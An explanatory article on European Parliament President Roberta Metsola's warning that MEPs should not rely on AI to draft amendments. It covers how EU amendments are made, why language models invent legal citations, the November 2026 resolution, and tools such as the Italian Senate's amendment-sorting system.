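# Metsola's Warning to MEPs on Using AI to Draft EU Laws

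## What Metsola said, and how MEPs write EU law

The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union (EU). It has 720 members (MEPs) from 27 countries. Most EU laws need the approval of both the Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Much of an MEP's work consists of writing changes to draft laws, questions to the European Commission (the EU's executive), speeches and resolutions. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT became common, some MEPs and their assistants have used AI for part of this writing.

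On Wednesday 4 November 2026, the Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, told MEPs not to rely on AI when they draft laws. Metsola, a centre-right politician from Malta, has held the office since January 2022. She presides over the plenary, the full sitting of all MEPs, and over the Bureau, a group of senior members that decides the Parliament's internal administrative matters. Her speeches are not binding, but this one indicates which way the leadership leans, and she gave it when the administration was about to present new AI guidelines to that leadership.

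### The remarks of 4 November

Metsola spoke at an event inside the Parliament about AI in its own work, which the Parliament's research service listed on its website. Max Griera of Politico Europe reported on it the same day. Much of the other coverage retells his article, so agreement among the outlets is weaker evidence than it seems. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) is the fullest retelling.

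By that account, Metsola first said that using AI to draft amendments, the changes members propose to a draft law, cannot replace a real debate with colleagues. She said AI can do some legal research but cannot supply the judgement that hard decisions need, and that elected members remain responsible for every decision. She also wanted the public to know when AI has played a part, because voters must be able to hold lawmakers to account.

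Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA* directly quotes Metsola's remark on amendments, in which she says that drafting with AI fundamentally cannot replace "un échange constructif avec un collègue" (a constructive exchange with a colleague). The French is probably a translation of what she said, so a single word can't support much interpretation. Still, an exchange with a colleague is smaller than a debate, since it can be just two members settling a clause in a corridor.

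In either wording, Metsola's objection would apply even to an error-free, well-written and legally sound amendment if its author had talked to nobody about it. It also applies to legal research, because a member who gets a correct answer to a legal question must still decide what the law ought to be. Evidence about whether AI tools still make mistakes is therefore only partly relevant to her warning.

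According to Le Monde Informatique, Metsola said citizens should know that AI has had a part in lawmaking and be able to identify the members responsible for a decision. The Parliament already largely meets the second demand, because it publishes committee amendments under the names of the MEPs who table them. But readers can't tell from an amendment how the member came up with the wording.

Some of the coverage made the warning sound stricter than it was. Someone who read only the headline of Kitson (2026), *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, would think she wanted MEPs to keep AI out of legislation altogether. Two paragraphs further down, Kitson writes that, according to Metsola, AI can help draft amendments. Stanciuc writes in the opening sentence that Metsola warned against "relying on" AI, which fits her reported remarks much better than "using".

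Neither Stanciuc nor Le Monde Informatique reports Metsola explicitly endorsing AI help, and Kitson's sentence may only spell out what her comparison implies. But the comparison does imply that she accepts such help. When she says that drafting with AI is no substitute for talking to colleagues, she is describing members who do both and criticizing those who skip the talking. Her call for openness also suggests acceptance, since there would be little to be open about if she expected the practice to end.

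The reports give no line between getting help from AI and relying on it. Suppose an MEP asks a chatbot for a first draft of an amendment, reads it, changes two words and tables it. Going by the reported remarks, whether the MEP relied on AI depends on whether she discussed the idea with anyone and had made up her own mind about it, which nobody could tell from the amendment itself.

Alessandro Chiocchetti, the secretary-general, who heads the Parliament's administration, sounded stricter than Metsola that day. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, he said that drafting and reviewing laws must remain the job of MEPs, although AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments. Taken literally, this means AI could sort amendments but not help word the laws. In Kitson's milder paraphrase, MEPs must remain *responsible* for drafting and assessing laws. The milder version is more likely to be what Chiocchetti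 meant, because at the same event he described coming guidelines that would have people disclose their use of AI and check its output. Such rules make sense only if people at the Parliament continue to write with AI.

Eight days later, on 12 November, the plenary took much the same position when it adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. As The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) summarises it, AI could support EU lawmaking but should not replace human political responsibility.

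Several chairs of parliamentary committees had already complained in July 2026, before the event, that MEPs and assistants were relying on AI for amendments and other legislative work, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. They pointed to a surge in amendments that needed translation, drafting styles they had come to recognise, and occasional references to laws that do not exist. The chairs asked the secretary-general for guidelines. By November officials were speaking of a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, and Chiocchetti described a case in which the Parliament's lawyers took two days to refute wrong legal advice from an AI tool.

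### The path of an amendment

When Metsola talks about MEPs drafting laws, she mostly means writing amendments. With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose an EU law. Its proposal reaches the Parliament as a finished text, with numbered articles that set out the rules and many introductory paragraphs, called recitals, that give the reasons for them. MEPs who want a different law have to amend this text phrase by phrase.

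The President refers the proposal to the committee that deals with the subject. The political groups in that committee divide the files among themselves, and one MEP becomes the rapporteur, the member in charge of the proposal. The other groups each name a "shadow" rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate for them. The rapporteur then writes a draft report, which consists mainly of amendments in two columns, with the Commission's wording on the left and the rapporteur's on the right, and sometimes a short justification underneath.

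Next, the committee sets a deadline for further amendments, which any MEP may table, even one who is not on the committee. Suppose the proposal gives national agencies six months to publish their results, and an MEP thinks three would be enough. She copies the article into the left-hand column, writes "three months" in the right-hand column, adds a short justification if she likes, and submits the amendment. It needs only her signature. She may write in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and the Parliament's translators put the text into others.

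The procedure would have been the same if she had asked a chatbot to go through the whole proposal and suggest forty improvements. That makes the committee stage the easiest place for AI-written text to enter EU legislation. The threshold is higher in plenary, where an amendment needs the backing of a committee, a political group, or one-twentieth of all members (36 people).

Many of the amendments submitted by the deadline contradict or nearly duplicate each other, so the rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs meet, usually several times, to negotiate compromise amendments. A compromise on the publication deadline might set it at four months, with an exception for small agencies. If the committee adopts it, the individual amendments on that point are dropped without a vote.

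Metsola's remark applies most strongly at this stage, because an amendment is a starting point for negotiation. Its author, or the shadow rapporteur of her group, has to explain to people who disagree with it why three months matters, what she would accept in return for dropping it, and which other articles depend on it. That requires having thought the matter through, and a member who tabled forty suggestions from a chatbot the night before the deadline may be unable to do it. The others will then have spent time on forty amendments that nobody is prepared to defend. No one has reported how often this happens, but the risk plausibly explains why Metsola spoke about her colleagues when her subject was a writing tool.

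The committee then votes on the amendments and on the report as a whole. It can also decide to open talks with the Council on the basis of that vote, unless a tenth of all MEPs, or groups of that size, ask for the plenary to decide. On larger files the plenary often votes anyway. A recent example is the next Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme. According to *European Parliament Plenary Session* (2026), published by the Parliament's research service (EPRS) for the second October session, the Commission had proposed €40.8 billion for the programme in 2028–2034, an increase of 49%. The culture and education committee wrote a report on the proposal, and the plenary was to vote on that report to set the Parliament's position for the negotiations.

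In those negotiations, called trilogues, a small team of MEPs led by the rapporteur meets the Council and the Commission. They work from a table that shows the three institutions' versions side by side, with a fourth column for what they agree. Any deal is provisional until the full Parliament and the Council approve it. AGILE, a €115 million programme for rapid defence innovation, had a provisional deal when MEPs took it up in the first October session. According to EPRS's *European Parliament Plenary Session* (2026) for that session, the committees on security and defence and on industry jointly shaped the final agreement. The deal keeps the original proposal's emphasis on smaller companies and start-ups.

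An amendment rarely becomes law as its author wrote it, because it first has to go through compromise talks, two votes and a negotiation with governments. Many readers therefore have a chance to catch an error such as a reference to a law that doesn't exist. But each of them also spends time on a bad amendment, whether or not it is adopted.

MEPs do write some texts from scratch. In an own-initiative report, a committee drafts a resolution on a subject of its choosing, without a proposal from the Commission. A chatbot is most tempting here because the rapporteur has no text to start from. But the resolution is not binding, so a mistake in it changes nobody's rights. Members can also have AI write an entire plenary speech or written question to the Commission, and the legal stakes there are low too.

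### Who helps an MEP to write

Very few MEPs do all this alone. Each picks accredited assistants, whom the Parliament employs, and in many offices an assistant reads the proposal, types up the amendments and submits them before the deadline. Policy advisers in the political groups keep each group's amendments consistent and often supply text for them. Companies, unions and campaign groups send MEPs ready-made amendments, hoping a member will table them.

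MEPs also get help from neutral staff. A committee's secretariat manages the file, receives the amendments and puts them in order for the vote. At the research service, now called European Parliament Research on its website, specialists analyse every proposal for substantial EU legislation at each stage of the procedure. The service also supports the committees, from the design of a policy to the evaluation of how a law works in practice, and runs a library for members. An MEP who wants to know what an existing directive requires can therefore ask a person, although a chatbot has the advantage of replying in seconds and at any hour.

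Two further groups, the lawyer-linguists and the Legal Service, deal with the law itself. Lawyer-linguists are trained in law and work in several languages. They advise on how to word an amendment so that it fits the rest of the text, review what a committee has adopted, and, once the Parliament has a deal with the Council, make sure that every language version states the same rule. The Legal Service gives the Parliament's bodies legal opinions, for instance on whether the EU has the power to adopt a measure, and represents the Parliament in court.

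Metsola's contrast between AI and the member's own judgement leaves out all these people. MEPs have long signed text that other people wrote, and a member who signs an assistant's amendment without reading it skips the exchange with colleagues, as does one who signs a chatbot's. But an assistant can say where a citation came from, and the member can learn what kinds of mistakes the assistant makes. A language model differs on both counts because of how it produces text.

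### How a language model comes to cite a law that does not exist

A language model is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting it until it is good at estimating how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. To write, the model computes these likelihoods, picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training steers the model towards answers that people find helpful. In this basic form, the model does not look anything up in a register of laws.

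EU citations follow a rigid pattern that a language model learns easily. Each gives the type of act, a year, a number, the institutions that adopted it, a date and a title. The EU's data protection law, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, appears in so many documents that a model will reproduce its number without trouble. For a little-known act on fishing gear, which appears in few documents, the model has learnt the pattern just as well but the digits only weakly, so it fills the gap with digits that look right. The result is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. The wording doesn't reveal the error, because the model writes just as fluently around an invented number as around a real one.

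The numbering system makes such errors harder to catch. Since 2015, EU regulations, directives and decisions have shared one running series of numbers each year, so an invented number in the usual range will often belong to a real act on another subject, such as the import duty on a chemical. A checker has to read the act to find the mistake, because confirming that the number exists is not enough. Citations of laws that do not exist are easier to detect, which may be one reason officials mention that kind of error.

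Many current AI tools can search the web or a legal database before they answer. This helps a great deal with citation numbers, since the model can copy them from a page it has found. It helps less when the cited act exists but does not contain the rule that the model attributes to it.

The reports from July and November give no count of how many such citations have reached the Parliament. Le Monde Informatique puts its sentence about the non-existent laws in the conditional mood, which French journalists use for claims they report without vouching for.

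### How many people use it

The Next Web reported that about 2,100 people across the Parliament, roughly 20% of staff, were using AI every day in July 2026.

Together the two numbers imply a total of some 10,500 people, nearly fifteen times the number of MEPs. Most of them therefore work in the administration or the members' offices, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 2,100 daily users are MEPs. The share could be anywhere from zero to about a third, if all 720 MEPs used AI daily.

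The report does not give the method behind the count. If the count came from log-ins to tools that the Parliament provides, it misses assistants who use chatbots on their private phones. The Parliament hopes to curb that habit by building its own AI platform, the EPGenAI Hub. If the count came from a survey, it depends on who replied and what they took "AI" to mean. The count also does not separate tasks. It treats someone who has a model translate an email every morning the same as someone who has it write amendments every day, and it leaves out an MEP who uses a model only just before a deadline, to write two hundred amendments at once.

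Testing Metsola's worry would require knowing the share of amendments whose wording came from a model. Daily use of AI is a poor guide to that share, and the Parliament has no records to calculate it from because MEPs do not have to disclose when AI helped them write an amendment.

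## The case for keeping drafting and decisions in members' hands

Metsola's warning rests on a view about who should make the law and answer for it afterwards, so it does not depend on how many amendments come from an AI model. That view has a milder and a stricter form.

In the milder form, AI may sort amendments, look up law and help with wording, while MEPs stay responsible for what they table and how they vote. This is probably what Metsola and Chiocchetti meant on 4 November. According to Kitson, Metsola insisted on *personal* responsibility, which suggests that an MEP could not blame the tool or the assistant who used it. More than 20 scholars and practitioners who specialise in parliaments took a similar line in AI guidelines for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2024), a British public body that supports parliaments abroad. They look forward to systems that help members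 reach informed judgements and compare a bill with existing law, and their guidelines also cover human autonomy.

The stricter form of this argument rules out using AI for whole tasks. Chiocchetti's remarks do so if one takes Stanciuc's version of them literally. Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP, has proposed a list of tasks that his party's members should not give to AI, including writing speeches and deciding how to vote.

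### The argument in steps

Metsola gave a warning and left most of the reasoning behind it unspoken. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Voters can remove an MEP at the next election, but they cannot remove a language model.
2. Anyone who proposes a change to the law owes other people reasons for it, and those people must be able to question whoever gives the reasons.
3. A compromise holds only if the people who made it stand by it afterwards.
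4. AI tools make mistakes, and other people lose time finding them.
5. So MEPs should keep the drafting and the decisions in their own hands.

Only the step in the argument about mistakes concerns the quality of the text, and Chiocchetti's story of the wrong legal advice supports only that step. It is also the step that will weaken the most as the tools improve.

The arguments about removal, reasons and compromise would hold even if a model wrote an amendment with every citation right and a rule that worked exactly as intended. Voters still could not vote the model out, and no negotiator could hold it to a promise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing on machines that take decisions for people, Braun similarly argues that handing over a decision matters more, socially and ethically, than the flaws of the system that receives it. But he also wants the debate to move from accountability,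 responsibility and transparency towards trustworthiness, whereas Metsola appeals to accountability. He is also writing about decisions, and an amendment is only a proposal.

### Removal, reasons and compromise

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007, under which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. For an MEP, the gravest consequence is losing the seat. The company behind a chatbot can lose customers or a lawsuit, but not because voters disliked an amendment.

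How easily voters can hold an individual MEP to account depends on where the MEP stands for election. In Germany, France and Spain, people vote for a party's list and cannot strike a name from it, so an MEP near the top is safe unless the whole party collapses. In Ireland and Malta, voters rank individual candidates. Metsola is Maltese and Andrews is Irish, so both can lose their seats on their own record, unlike many of their colleagues. Even in those two countries, few voters will hear who tabled a particular committee amendment.

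The step about removal has a bigger gap, because it requires only that a person sign the amendment. An MEP who tables forty chatbot amendments unread can lose her seat just as easily as one who wrote every word. Hanna Pitkin described the general problem in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that defining a representative simply as someone whom voters can call to account at the end of a term leaves open what the representative should do during the term. Pitkin wanted representatives to act in the interest of the people they represent and to be responsive to them. Signing unread text fails that standard even if voters punish it later.

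Metsola's point about judgement has an older source in Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his industry, meaning that he would not simply vote as they instructed. Six years later he gave up the seat because it was clear that Bristol would not re-elect him. Burke's case depends on members deciding for themselves and on voters being able to remove them for it. If an MEP adopts a model's view without forming her own, voters can still remove her, but they don't get the judgement she owes them.

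The step about reasons has support in the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that laws get their legitimacy partly from the reasons people exchange about them. In *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson call giving reasons the first and most important requirement of deliberative democracy. A chatbot seems able to meet this requirement, since anyone can question it and it will explain an amendment at any length, perhaps better than a tired MEP would.

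A chatbot's answers commit nobody. Suppose an MEP tells a shadow rapporteur that agencies must publish their results within three months because the budget vote comes in the fourth. If the vote moves, the shadow rapporteur can ask her to drop the amendment, and she will look unreasonable if she refuses. A chatbot will also give a reason for three months, and an equally fluent reason for six if asked. An MEP can adopt a reason that a chatbot suggested. Once she has given it in a meeting as her own and accepted the consequences, it commits her as much as a reason she thought of herself.

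Compromise is where I'd expect the least trouble from a better model, and it is where the argument is strongest.

In two meetings, the negotiators agreed on four months with an exception for small agencies, and the shadow rapporteurs told each other how their groups would vote. The rapporteur needs those promises in the trilogue, where she has to tell the Council what the Parliament will accept. A model could have suggested the same compromise in a few seconds, perhaps in the same wording, but she would still have lacked the promises, however good the text.

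So the argument requires an MEP to understand her amendment, defend it and bargain over it, all of which she can do without having written it. The stricter form, which concludes that drafting itself must stay with MEPs, also has to assume that people come to understand a rule by writing it. This is plausible, since someone choosing between "shall" and "may" has to decide whether the agency gets a choice. But it is a claim about how people learn, which needs evidence, and it has little bearing on an MEP whose assistant would have done the writing anyway.

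### The resolution of 12 November

The Parliament put part of this view into a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI in European integration (2025/2118(INI)). It began as an own-initiative report by the constitutional affairs committee, with Emmanouil Kefalogiannis as rapporteur. He is a Greek member of the European People's Party, the centre-right group that includes Metsola. The committee approved his report in October, according to Cretalive's *Υπερψηφίστηκε η έκθεση Κεφαλογιάννη για τις συνταγματικές πτυχές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), and the plenary adopted it on 12 November. The resolution is non-binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes.

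MEPs declared that AI should not replace political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, and that its use in the EU institutions should stay under human oversight. According to The Brussels Times' summary, they also welcomed AI's help with evidence-based policymaking and with simplifying and evaluating EU legislation. A majority of the plenary now supports this milder form of the view.

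The statements on responsibility and automated decisions were not in Kefalogiannis's draft of 25 March, the European Parliament's *θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στο πλαίσιο της ευρωπαϊκής ολοκλήρωσης* (2026), so members must have added them later. Kefalogiannis started from the EU treaties, which base the Union on representative democracy and provide for citizens to be directly represented in the Parliament. He inferred that the Parliament has a special responsibility for democratic accountability wherever technology affects how the EU institutions work, and that AI in those institutions must remain "human-centric".

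Kefalogiannis's draft is mostly about the Parliament's oversight of other people's AI. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026), which announced a meeting with national parliamentarians in April, presents parliamentary involvement as indispensable to legitimacy and public accountability, but it is discussing a global process that might lead to an international convention. Μουζακίτη's *Το ευρωπαϊκό στοίχημα για την AI* (2026) reports that after the vote Kefalogiannis again named democratic accountability as a priority, alongside technological sovereignty, international cooperation and social cohesion. These are all much larger matters than who words an amendment in committee.

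He was not hostile to AI in legal work either. The draft mentions hallucinations as a risk to reliable information, but it also calls for AI tools to find national and regional laws that need changing after the EU legislates, and to spot overlaps and contradictions between them.

The ban on "purely automated" political decisions would rarely apply to anything that happens in the Parliament today. An MEP who tables a chatbot's amendment unread has still tabled it, and her colleagues still vote on it. EU data protection law has the same difficulty, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to let through any decision that a human rubber-stamps. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of that gap by ruling that a computed credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A comparable reading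 of the resolution would cover an MEP who always votes as a model recommends. It would be harder to enforce, though, because a court can examine a bank's lending records, while an MEP does not have to give anyone her reasons for a vote.

The proposed AI observatory is the most concrete part of the resolution. In the March draft, it is a permanent unit inside the Parliament's administration that would serve all committees and draw on existing staff and expertise. It would have no power to regulate or enforce. Kefalogiannis wanted it to monitor the AI systems the Parliament uses, including who answers for them and whether anyone can explain their output. He also wanted it to attend meetings of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how the EU's AI Act works in practice. The adopted version still describes a budget-neutral unit, which would evaluate AI-related laws and study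 AI's effects on democratic processes and the balance between the institutions. MEPs who must answer for decisions about AI could consult the unit, but it would not check whether they understood their own amendments.

It is hard to tell from the totals why 133 members voted against the resolution. It also calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, a reform of European electoral law, new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a preference for European AI tools. A member could reject any of these and still believe that people should make political decisions. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, describes an October debate on the global governance of AI in which MEPs broadly supported international cooperation but disagreed over how far governments should regulate. That debate concerned a different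 text, so it can only suggest motives for the November vote.

The principle predates ChatGPT. In January 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on military and civilian uses of AI by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Its press release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the statement that AI can replace neither human decision-making nor human contact. MEPs were then thinking about weapons and public services, but by 2026 they had to apply the principle to their own offices.

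### Andrews's list

Andrews tried to do that in a draft policy on generative AI in June 2026. He belongs to Fianna Fáil, a centrist Irish party that won four seats in the 2024 European election, and he circulated the paper to his party colleagues in the Parliament. He wrote it with the help of AI. According to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy*, the paper calls communicating with constituents, speaking in parliament and deciding on legislation "essential elements of democracy". It then sorts an MEP's tasks into restricted and acceptable uses of AI:

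| Task | On the restricted list | On the acceptable list |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to vote | Yes | No |
| Speeches in parliament | Yes | No |
| Press quotes and opinion pieces | Yes | No |
| Parliamentary questions | Yes | Yes, as help with drafting |
| Correspondence | Yes, with constituents | Yes, as help with drafting |
| Amendments | No | Yes, as help with drafting |
| Policy options and counterarguments | No | Yes |
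| Social media content | No | Yes |

Parliamentary questions and correspondence appear on both lists. Andrews may have meant to restrict letters to constituents and allow letters to everyone else, but that explanation doesn't work for parliamentary questions. The more charitable reading is that AI may assist with a question but not write it. This distinction is sensible, but like Metsola's warning, it doesn't specify where help becomes reliance, so an MEP who wants to follow the policy still won't know whether she may ask a chatbot for a first draft.

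Andrews's treatment of amendments is harder to defend. If deciding on legislation is an essential element of democracy, the texts that change legislation should be among the most protected. Yet Andrews lets AI help with amendments while protecting speeches and opinion pieces, which change no law. On amendments, the task Metsola singled out, this supposedly stricter policy is looser than Chiocchetti's literal words.

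Perhaps the list instead follows the principle that people should not get a machine's words when they think they are getting their MEP's. They expect a speech, a quote or a letter to be in the member's own voice, but don't expect that of a phrase like "within three months". This explains most of the restricted list, but not why social media content is acceptable, since followers take a post to be the member's own words at least as readily as they do a press quote.

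The policy on voting is clear, but it may protect less than it appears to. It forbids using AI to choose a position but allows using it to generate policy options and counterarguments. An MEP who picks from three options that a model wrote makes a real choice, but only among those three. The same is true when a human adviser writes the options, which is routine for MEPs.

Andrews's use of AI for the paper breaks none of the restrictions that The Irish Times reports, and in one respect it is an example of the milder view working in practice. His name is on the paper, so his colleagues can ask him why questions appear twice, and he has to correct the error whether he or the tool made it.

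### The objection that MEPs have always signed other people's texts

Before AI, members could leave drafting to assistants, group advisers and lobbyists, and anyone who defends drafting as the member's own job has to explain why that was acceptable. Members don't always decide for themselves how to vote, either. They may vote on hundreds of amendments in a plenary sitting, and most follow their political group's list of how to vote on each.

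The Parliament's own documents show that signing an amendment is only loosely tied to writing it. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) collects, over 193 pages, the 370 amendments to a single non-binding report that the legal affairs committee had before it in September 2025. Eight members signed the first one, a change to the line that lists the relevant treaty articles. Probably one office wrote it and seven members agreed to add their names.

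John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a large elected assembly is unfit to draft laws. He wanted a small commission of experts to write them, and Parliament to pass them, reject them or send them back. The EU already works partly this way, since the Commission writes the proposals. If Mill was right, it is hard to see why MEPs should insist on writing the amendments.

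One answer is that an assembly often expresses its will in the details. Whether agencies get three months or six is a political choice, even though it looks like a drafting one. Mill's plan also kept people in charge of the text. Parliament could have a commissioner removed for misconduct or for refusing to draft what it asked for, and a member who didn't understand a clause could summon the person who wrote it.

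The Parliament's procedures for outside help also rely on there being someone to question. The European Parliament's draft report *Institutional aspects of the Report on the future of European Competitiveness* (2025) has an annex for the entities or persons from whom its rapporteur, Brando Benifei, received input. The finished committee report *the impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025) also has a declaration of input, and it ends with a roll-call vote that records how each committee member voted. A reader who suspects that a company shaped a paragraph can therefore ask the rapporteur or the company about it.

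When a lobbyist or an assistant writes an amendment, at least one person knows what it is for, even if the MEP who signed it does not. If an MEP or an assistant takes an amendment from a chatbot and tables it unread, there may be no such person. This problem is new with AI. The accountability argument is therefore narrower but firmer if it requires that somebody who can be questioned has understood the text before the committee receives it, rather than specifying who writes it.

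A lobbyist understands an amendment because an employer or client stands to gain from it, but may explain it misleadingly for the same reason. An MEP who reads a chatbot's draft closely, checks it and discusses it with the other groups does better by Metsola's standard than one who forwards a trade association's text. A committee chair could tell the two MEPs apart without any software by asking each what the amendment would change and why. With 370 amendments on one file, though, the chair would have time to ask about only a few.

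## The case for using AI more in lawmaking

Supporters of AI in lawmaking argue that MEPs have too little time. An MEP with a few assistants can't read every existing law that a new proposal affects. If software did some of the reading, members would have more time for the debate that Metsola wants.

### What a small office cannot check by hand

An MEP might want national agencies to publish their results within three months instead of six. Her amendment changes one word, but the six-month deadline may also appear in a recital, an annex and an article on fines for late publication. Another EU law may already require the same agencies to report on the same subject once a year, and a third may define "publish" in a way that rules out what she intends. If she misses any of these, she creates a contradiction that the lawyer-linguists have to find later or a court has to resolve once the law applies.

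This search keeps getting harder. In *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring the Application of EU Law*, Sartor and Dal Pont (2025) write that EU texts are growing in number and length, and use terms that don't match those of national law. The two work on AI and law at the University of Bologna and wrote the study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. They suggest that drafters use AI to collect every existing definition of a term, compare a new provision with older ones, and look for contradictions, duplicates and inconsistent terminology.

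A keyword search already does part of this, but it misses a law that says "make available to the public" when the MEP typed "publish". Newer tools avoid this by converting each passage of law into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software does the same with the amendment, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to a language model along with the amendment. With this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model compares the few texts it is given instead of relying on what it learnt in training.

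The case for such a checking tool is strong because its mistakes do little harm. An MEP can dismiss a false alarm in a minute by reading the passage and seeing that there is no conflict. If the tool misses a real conflict, she is no worse off than she was without it, provided she doesn't take the absence of a warning as proof that there is no conflict.

People are also slow at comparing versions of a text. The US House of Representatives launched a tool for this, the Comparative Print Suite, in October 2022. *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool uses colours and strikethroughs to show how two versions of a bill differ, or how a bill would change the law in force. It also warns the user when it cannot carry out an amendment, for instance because of a drafting mistake. The report puts the tool's accuracy at 90%. MEPs would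 welcome something similar when they receive a forty-page compromise the evening before a vote.

Language models can also help members work in a second language. MEPs negotiate many compromises in English and at short notice. A member who argues well in Latvian can lose a point because she doesn't find the English phrase in time, or accept a wording because she misjudges its effect. A model can explain the difference between two phrasings and suggest a third. This use fits Metsola's aim better than any other that supporters propose, because it helps members talk to each other.

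Supporters often add that AI would most help members with few staff. In the European Parliament, every MEP gets the same staff allowance, but political groups differ in the support they provide. A large group has advisers for every committee, while a shadow rapporteur from a small one may rely on an adviser who covers several, and MEPs who belong to no group have no group advisers. A good tool would give these MEPs some of the help their colleagues already have. But a large group can also pay for better tools and for people to check the output, so AI is likely to narrow the gap only if the Parliament gives everyone the same tools.

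### Warborn's report and the study behind it

The legal affairs committee gave AI some political backing on 28 January 2026. It approved an own-initiative report by Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, by 17 votes to 4 with one abstention, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on European Commission to rethink ‘one in, one out’ approach*. The next day, Europe.Table's *EU legislation* (2026) said in its headline that the committee "calls for use of AI tools".

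AI is a small part of Warborn's report, which is mainly about the burden of EU rules on business. He wants the Commission to go beyond "one in, one out", its practice of offsetting the burdens of new laws by removing existing burdens in the same policy area. Tuida News' *MEPs want to boost EU competitiveness through better law-making* includes his statement after the vote, which is about competitiveness and clear rules and doesn't mention AI.

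On 10 March the plenary adopted the report as a resolution, the European Parliament's *European Union regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality* (2026). The vote was 493 to 92, with 44 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the same title. AI comes up in one recital and two of the 50 paragraphs. The recital lists legislative drafting among the stages of lawmaking where AI brings possibilities and challenges. In one of the paragraphs, Parliament sees great potential for AI to make it cheaper to comply with the law and easier to find information about it. In the other, Parliament calls on the Commission to test language models for monitoring how EU law is working in the member states, so that the Commission can detect breaches sooner and answer complaints faster.

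Neither paragraph asks MEPs to draft with AI. Elsewhere in the resolution, members urge all three institutions to write clearly, keep new laws consistent with existing ones, and avoid duplication and contradictions. AI's supporters say it can help with this, but the members didn't link AI to these goals. Anyone who cites the Warborn report as the Parliament's endorsement of AI drafting is therefore overstating it. The resolution is also non-binding, so the Commission can ignore the request about monitoring.

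That request follows Sartor and Dal Pont's first recommendation almost phrase by phrase, including "proactive solutions to emerging issues", so Warborn or his staff almost certainly worked from the study.

Sartor and Dal Pont also recommended AI support for drafting. They expected it to produce shorter laws that are easier to understand and fit better with existing EU and national law, which would make breaches easier to detect. They also wanted the Parliament to share in decisions about which AI tools monitor EU law, with the help of a permanent working group on AI and better lawmaking. The March resolution contains neither idea, though the AI observatory that the plenary backed in November resembles the working group.

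The study is stronger evidence of AI's potential than of its results so far. The drafting uses it lists are possibilities, and the existing projects it examined for monitoring EU law had produced limited results in particular sectors. It also identifies the danger that Metsola described. It argues that if AI systems write most of an amendment and nobody knowledgeable checks it, MEPs remain responsible on paper but in practice hand part of the political choice to the companies that build the systems. It still recommends that the Parliament go ahead, with human review, common standards and training as safeguards.

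### Tools that sort amendments

The Italian Senate has used software to sort amendments for about a decade. Its rules require senators to vote on the amendments to each article in a fixed order: first those that delete the whole article, then those that replace it, then deletions, replacements and additions within it, and finally proposals for extra articles. This order spares senators from voting on changes to an article they have already deleted. Sorting the amendments by hand takes specialists a long time.

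Since 2016, Italian Senate staff have used a system called GEM (*Gestore Emendamenti*, "amendment manager") to group and order amendments. The Senato della Repubblica's *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (2025) explains how it works. One component, Similis, compares the amendments' texts and gives similar ones the same colour, which takes seconds even with thousands of amendments. Another identifies what kind of change each amendment makes and proposes a voting order. A third, Linkoln, turns references to Italian and EU laws into links, so that staff can check whether an amendment fits with existing legislation. Staff must approve the proposed order before the amendments go to the committee or the plenary.

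Grouping amendments by wording can put together texts that look alike but mean different things. Palmirani and colleagues give the example of "art. 3" and "art. 13", which differ by one character but may be unrelated. A clerk can tolerate such errors, because amendments proposing three, four and five months belong together anyway and she can move a stray one. *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments*, an account by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments, says the Senate is now exploring ways to group amendments by meaning as well.

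GEM was still experimental when Roberto Calderoli, an opposition senator, submitted 82,730,460 algorithm-generated amendments to a constitutional reform on 23 September 2015. Staff used GEM to put all of them in order within three days. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, then excluded nearly all of them from the vote, because examining them would have blocked the chamber's work for an incalculable time.

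General-purpose chatbots may be able to do some of the same work. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) describes a test in which Federico Bonomi, Nicola Lupo and Giovanni Piccirilli gave ChatGPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the tasks of a committee chair and her staff. The models had to check whether amendments met the formal and substantive requirements, put them in voting order and explain their effects. The three concluded that such models could be "a significant ally" if parliaments integrated them properly. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the test probably understates what a chatbot could do for a committee today.

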